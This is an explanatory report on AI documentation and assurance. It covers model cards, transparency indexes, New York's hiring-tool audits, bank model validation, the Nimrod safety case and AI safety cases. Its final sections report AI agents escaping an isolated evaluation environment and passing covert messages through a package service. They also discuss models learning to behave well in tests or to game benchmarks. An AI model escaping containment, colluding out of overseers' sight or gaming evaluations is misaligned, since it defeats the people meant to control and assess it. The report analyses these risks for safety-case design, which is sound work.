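| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
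| Policy on acceptable uses | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions under which the model fails. These warnings are as uninformative as the hospital's note that performance may vary.

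More popular models did not have more thorough documentation. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related and other governance terms the documentation contained, while the developer's identity mattered much more. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because having a card may attract users even if adding test details to it does not attract more.

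Chae and colleagues also note that few model cards disclose in a standard way whether a model was trained on an older model's outputs. Developers often train models partly on such outputs, and the new model may pick up the older one's behavior, such as which requests it refuses. This gap affects anyone who builds on another company's model. In NIST's default profile, the field for a model's lineage is optional.

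### Can anyone repeat the published tests?

A model card with many scores may still lack the settings needed to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database that combines published results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or the limit on answer length.

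Where both a developer and a third party had reported on the same test, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers none. The true gap could be smaller, because some details may exist in a paper or code repository that nobody has added to the database. But a buyer who has to search several sources for the settings will often give up.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 51.9% of the groups where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The organisations may have used different prompts or settings, so the differences do not establish that anyone was dishonest.

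Reports on dangerous capabilities have similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, because existing reports often gave third parties too little information to judge the quality of the tests. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist before publication, as can critics afterwards.

### Scoring companies for transparency

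The best-known attempt to turn disclosure into a score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford in 2023. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point, which a company earns by disclosing a particular fact, such as the computing power it used for training. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The companies could respond before the researchers settled the scores.

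The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published more about their evaluations, but often too little for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

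The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. The 2025 edition covered four companies for the first time, two of which had the lowest scores. It also used new indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team set a higher standard for several of them. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing less. Still, some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

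Another scoring system from the same month ranked some companies very differently. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used three language models to read public documents about 50 AI models and vote on whether each item was detailed, only mentioned or absent. The scoring cost less than $3 in total. xAI scored about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the Index.

Both scores could be fair, because the Atlas and the Index weight disclosures differently. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, which xAI's documentation covers at length, and only 15% to training data, so a developer that published nothing about its data could still score 85%. The Index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to the resources that go into a model, of which data is the largest part. A buyer checking whether a model resists misuse would learn more from the Atlas,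 while an author checking whether a company trained on their books would learn more from the Index.

The two scores help a buyer find companies that leave out information, but the buyer then has to read the documents. Neither score measures how well a model works.

### Why developers withhold detail

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, argued for publishing less when it responded to NIST's outline in *Business Software Alliance Comments* (2025). Its main arguments were that details of how a company selects and processes its data can be trade secrets, that publishing them could weaken the company against its competitors, that some details could help attackers, and that publishing technical information would do little for public trust because most people lack the expertise to use it.

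BSA would instead give each audience a different amount of information. Regulators could see the most, business customers could see technical details under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would get an overview in plain language. In its draft, NIST accepts part of this argument. It advises companies to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents, and notes that evaluation results can help attackers as well as buyers.

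These arguments are fairly strong for training data and methods, which a competitor could copy, but weaker for most test results. If the CV-screening firm published that its software missed 10% of qualified women, along with the number of women tested, a rival could not use these figures to build a better product. Exceptions include secret benchmark questions and step-by-step accounts of how testers got past a safeguard.

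People who can't use technical detail themselves can also benefit when others read it on their behalf. Few patients would have understood an AUC, but the researchers in Michigan did, and hospitals elsewhere learned from their work. Under a tiered system, such researchers would need the company's permission to see this detail unless they belonged to a group that already had access.

IBM's score of 95 is some evidence that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. This may not hold for every developer, since the three highest scorers in the Index all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do. Mamirov and colleagues offer a plainer explanation for thin documentation: it takes staff time, and few people can tell when it is incomplete. A company that skips the work saves money and seldom faces consequences.

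### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, removes some of that discretion. Employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment.

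The audit centres on one number, the impact ratio. For a tool that selects or rejects people, it is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. Federal guidelines from 1978 used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, so 0.75 would be a warning sign. The city sets no minimum, however, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has met the law's audit requirement. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

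The ratio becomes unreliable when few people apply. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the same ratio of 0.75, with equal numbers of men and women.

| Applicants in each group | Women selected | Men selected | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

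With 100 applicants in each group, the result is compatible with a tool that selects women half as often as men and with one that selects them slightly more often. The auditor does not have to publish a confidence interval, but the summary must include the number of applicants in each group so that readers can calculate one. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing figures that are mostly noise, but it leaves members of small groups without a ratio.

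An employer can get a larger sample by pooling its data with data from other employers that use the same tool. The city allows this if the employer has given its own data to the auditor or has never used the tool before. Pooling makes the ratio more precise but can hide a problem at one company, as in this invented example.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
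| Employer A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Nine other employers | 360 of 900 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 1.00 |
| All ten together | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.95 |

Employer A could publish the pooled ratio of 0.95 even though the tool selects women from A's own applicants at half the rate of men. The gap might arise because A's jobs or applicants differ from those of the other employers, much as the sepsis alert performed differently from one hospital to the next.

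Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a decision. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, even if the employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women are interviewed at 20 / 80 = 0.25 times the men's rate, a disparity that the audit does not measure even when it is complete and correct.

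The ratio measures demographic parity, not whether the tool picks the right people. The ambulance system satisfied demographic parity despite its unequal catch rates, and a tool that selected applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. The required audit also does not cover age or disability, so older applicants cannot learn from it how the tool treats people their age.

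### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the legal definition because a recruiter still made the decision. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to publish its reasons.

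Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500, though fines can add up daily. The published audits may therefore make the tools in use look better than they are.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

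Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. A public register would help. Every employer that uses screening software would name the tool there and either link to the audit or explain why no audit is required. Outsiders could then tell an exempt employer from one that had failed to publish, and inspectors would know which employers to investigate.

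## Independent challenge: bank model validation and the Nimrod safety case

Readers of a published audit or model card have to find its weaknesses on their own. Two older practices include the search for weaknesses in the documentation process. American banks assign people to challenge their important models. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, laid out so that a reviewer can challenge each step. Investigators have examined a serious failure of each practice: JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 and the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006.

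### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models banks use to estimate risks, set prices and decide on loans. NIST cites the Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, in its Playbook. The guidance centers on effective challenge, in which informed people who did not build a model look for its limitations and can get it changed.

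Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the trading desk's profits has little incentive to find fault. A junior analyst may find a serious fault but be unable to delay the launch. A validator has to question the model itself, whereas a certification auditor checks how an organisation runs its processes.

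Validation has three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | What the validator does | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examines the design, the assumptions, the data and the developers' own tests | Asks why a model built on people with salaries should work for farmers |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares the model's output with what happened | Finds that 5% of borrowers defaulted where the model had estimated 2% |
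| Ongoing monitoring | Checks whether the model still works as conditions change | Notices that the share of self-employed applicants has doubled |

The Michigan study of the sepsis alert was in effect an outcomes analysis, but nobody had assigned the researchers to do it. A bank that followed SR 11-7 would have made someone responsible for that work before using the model, and would have reviewed the model at least once a year. The guidance also called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions.

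### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. Challengers still need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance to national banks.

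The new guidance is less strict with banks in several ways. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance drops the yearly review, and the timing of validation now depends on the model. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation is complete, giving more attention to the model's limitations and perhaps restricting its use.

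In its passage on documentation, now two sentences long, the Federal Reserve says adequate documentation helps keep operations going and track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The passage no longer includes the test of whether an outsider could understand the model from its documentation, which was the most useful part for anyone who had to challenge the model.

SR 26-2 covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a lender's model that estimates default risk from income and debt, but not to a language model that reads applicants' bank statements. For tools outside its scope, the agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls under its general risk management.

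The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems and who challenges them. By the summer, examiners were already asking related questions about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

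### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that partly fills this gap. The framework has 16 components and applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

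Documentation, testing and independent challenge belong to a group of components called "Assurance", which concerns evidence that controls continue to work. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may record certain facts about an agent before deployment and after any material change. These include what the agent is and is not for, who can call on it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. An examiner can compare this record with the agent's actual permissions and find a fault without running the model, for example if the record limits the agent to drafting letters but its account can transfer money.

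How much a bank tests a model, and how independent the testers are, may depend on how important the model's use is. For more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may test, as well as document, its arrangements for detecting, containing and recovering from failures. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. This would be useful for an agent that might handle 100,000 payments correctly and then send one very large payment to a criminal.

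Independent challenge partly overlaps with internal audit. The OCC suggests that higher-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation", which makes independence a matter of degree. For example, a bank might have another team review a drafting tool, but hire an outside firm to test an agent that moves money by attacking it.

The framework repeatedly uses the word "may" and sets no enforceable requirements or expectations for banks, so a bank with an untested agent has not breached it. But banks can read the examiners' questions in advance, which gives those that want to avoid a difficult examination a reason to prepare good answers. The OCC discloses that it wrote the framework with help from AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

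### A model that passed its review

JPMorgan's losses show how a bank can have a separate review group and an accurate warning on file, and still use a faulty model. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office held such large positions in credit derivatives that it exceeded a limit on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which the bank's Model Review Group had approved. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The office kept adding to its positions, and the bank lost about $6.2 billion.

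JPMorgan published its own investigation in January 2013. Staff had run the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand. The modeller had intended one formula to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended result is

10 / 105 ≈ 9.5%,

while the spreadsheet would give

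10 / 210 ≈ 4.8%.

The mistake made movements look half as large as they were, which made the portfolio look less risky. The investigators could not establish exactly how much it had lowered the VaR. They also could not establish when it had entered the spreadsheet, so the reviewers may never have seen it.

The reviewers had, however, seen the conditions that made such a mistake likely. The Model Review Group had the competence to identify the manual process as "error prone", and the office had agreed to automate it, but the group approved the model without making the office do so first. Nine months earlier, SR 11-7 had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. The reviewers had also done only limited back-testing (comparing the model's estimates with actual losses), and the office had pressed them to finish quickly.

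Such cases cannot establish how often validation works, because a fault that validators catch usually stays in the bank's internal files. Some broader evidence comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), in which Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Supervisors had to approve the models before use, but the banks still systematically underestimated the risk of their loans, and those with more to gain from low estimates underestimated it more. This is evidence that approval did not remove the banks' incentive to underestimate risk, though it does not measure how many worse models the supervisors had kept out.

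A bank could learn more from its own review records. Suppose 20% of the models that developers submit have a serious fault, and validators send back 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Of every 100 models, they approve 8 faulty and 72 sound, so the share with a serious fault falls from 20% of submitted models to 10% of approved ones. If they instead send back 5% of each kind, the share stays at 20%, and approval is no evidence that a model is sound. An examiner who sees 200 approvals should therefore ask how many models the validators sent back, why, and what the developers changed.

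### A small assurance case, and what defeats it

Validators need something specific to challenge, and they may not be able to tell from a folder of test reports what the tests are meant to show. An assurance case consists of a claim the author wants the reader to believe, evidence such as test results and other facts, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

In its case for the call-ranking system, the ambulance service might claim that the system fails safely, meaning that urgent callers still get help first when it fails. The service might argue that a failure does little harm if dispatchers notice it quickly, can rank calls by hand and later get a working system back.

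| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dispatchers notice a failure within 30 seconds. | Engineers shut down the server 20 times, and the alarm sounded within 30 seconds every time. |
| Dispatchers can rank calls safely by hand. | In four unannounced drills at the busiest hour, they put every simulated cardiac arrest first. |
| The system returns in working order. | It restarted within four minutes in all 20 tests and ranked a set of test calls correctly. |

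A reviewer who checks each row will find nothing wrong, but the alarm sounds only when the server stops responding. If a software fault freezes the list of calls while the server keeps running, no alarm sounds. The dispatchers see an ordinary screen with old rankings, so nobody starts ranking by hand, and a new caller with a cardiac arrest doesn't appear on the list.

This counter-argument, which engineers call a defeater, defeats the case even though every test result in it is true. Some defeaters are direct evidence that a claim is false, such as a drill in which the dispatchers panicked. The frozen screen instead shows that the evidence is not enough to support the claim, because the engineers tested only one kind of failure and the claim covers all kinds.

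The service could fix the safety case by sending a simulated cardiac arrest call through the system every minute, hidden from the dispatchers, and sounding the alarm if the call does not reach the top of the list. The reviewer might then ask about a fault that affects only calls in Spanish. The safety case should list these objections and the answers to them, since a later reader can learn more about the system from the objections than from the 20 successful shutdowns.

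### How sure is the reader supposed to be?

Many assurance cases end with a flat claim that a system is safe, without a probability. Adding one is harder than it looks. If the reader is 95% sure of each of the three smaller claims, confidence that all three are true could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how far the doubts overlap. With 20 smaller claims, the lower limit falls to zero. (If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95^20 ≈ 36%.)

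A small doubt about the argument can also outweigh an impressive number in the evidence. Let *y* be the highest chance of a disaster if the case is sound, and *x* the chance that it is unsound. If the reader knows nothing about the risk in an unsound case, the overall chance of a disaster could be as high as

*x* + (1 − *x*) × *y*.

If the tests support a limit of one in 10,000 and the reader is 95% sure that the case is sound, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.05, or about one in 20. This is a pessimistic upper limit, since an unsound argument does not make a disaster certain. Still, the reader would gain far more by looking for another problem like the frozen screen than by improving the one-in-10,000 figure.

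### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when escaped fuel reached a very hot air duct. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

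The danger grew out of design changes over two decades. The aircraft had a hot-air duct from the start, engineers extended the system in about 1979, and they fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared a safety case that should have identified these hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

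Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to complete. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished. A reader with no knowledge of fuel systems could have discovered that the work was incomplete by counting those entries.

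BAE wrote the safety case for the Ministry, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to the review, QinetiQ supported the case without reading BAE's reports or otherwise checking its work. The Ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and had also failed to read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's independence from BAE did not help catch the errors because QinetiQ had not examined the work.

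Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended that safety cases be renamed "risk cases", kept short and easy to understand, and produced as far as possible by the people who operate the equipment. The new name matters because someone who has to write a "safety case" starts by assuming that the equipment is safe.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, took this objection further in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. Because of confirmation bias, people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She prefers to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Reviewers assigned to write defeaters do much the same, so her criticism applies most strongly to safety cases that nobody is required to challenge.

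### OpenAI's safety cases

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a particular setting. OpenAI wants to use safety cases earlier. In guidelines dated 28 September 2026, it argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

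The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI describes them as early and expects them to change. It also concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It then included safety cases in the account of its risk management published in November, which also describes the 35-second halt.

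日本時事新聞 reports that an OpenAI model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence is inadequate, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two kinds of report that the company's advisory group reads. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold at which it becomes dangerous, and a Safeguards Report explains how the company designed its protections and verified that they work. The group estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model. In the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of company leaders, and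 OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

By the standard banks use, such a group probably has the expertise to challenge a safety case and the standing to be heard. Its independence is much weaker, because its members lead the company that wants to release the model. Outsiders could add some independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The best sign that this works would be a published objection followed by a change in OpenAI's plans.

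### Which arguments could support a safety case for AI?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe into four categories. The last column of the table gives one possible defeater for each category.

| Argument | What the developer would have to show | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. | The testers failed to bring out its full abilities. |
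| Control | Outside measures, such as isolation and monitoring, would stop it. | The model finds a route that nobody had considered. |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but would not. | It has learned to behave well in tests. |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. | The advisers have the same fault as the model. |

OpenAI has already encountered the defeater for control. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its models escaped an environment meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. A safety case written in June could have included accurate tests of the network boundary but omitted the package service.

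OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems, but the agent that got online on 20 September still escaped through a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to break the isolation. These tests are a sensible way to find defeaters, and a safety case should include how long the models tried and what they found. The tests are less convincing as proof that no way out remains, since the next model may be better at finding one.

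### Criticism and replies

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project doubts that these gaps can be closed soon. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a proposal to make a company halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while companies pressed to continue. Dangerous work would then probably go on with the auditors' approval, a worry for which the Nimrod case is a good precedent.

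The essay also objects that reviews before deployment may come too late. Thieves could steal a company's dangerous research even if it never deploys anything, and a company that is unsure it can stop safely should not wait until danger is close. OpenAI plans to require documentation before training continues, which partly addresses this objection but does not make the arguments any easier to assess.

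One reply is that writing the argument down is useful even if it fails. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents an explicit argument as a way to stress-test a risk assessment, because developers and outsiders can more easily spot what is missing. It also notes that a safety case covers a particular system, whereas a company's safety framework is a policy for the whole organisation. A company that cannot complete the argument has learned something important, but this helps only if the company acts on it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, which is evidence that it can resist the pressure to continue. However, an escape prompted that pause, not a reviewer's objection to a document.

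Judging how confident to be in a safety case remains the hardest part. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not give serious help to cyber attackers. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped to improve the case. Numbers from a panel of experts would at least show a board whether the reviewers were 60% or 99% sure, which it cannot learn from the word "safe".

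Bisconti and Galisai think assurance cases suit AI because engineers cannot yet prove most AI systems safe by examining how they work internally. They want standards to supply a template and a vocabulary so that assessors, such as the EU's notified bodies, can challenge the reasoning in a case, but they expect that developing these will take repeated trials across many products. A template would make gaps easier to see, but a hurried company could treat it as a set of boxes to fill in, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

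In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing and verification is ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to game them. Cotra values outside reviewers but thinks the field cannot develop safety standards from judgments that others cannot inspect. If a company published the evidence behind its safety case, researchers it had not chosen could look for defeaters too. It would have to withhold some details, such as working methods of escape, but it could publish the claims, the test conditions and the objections its reviewers raised, including those it had not answered.
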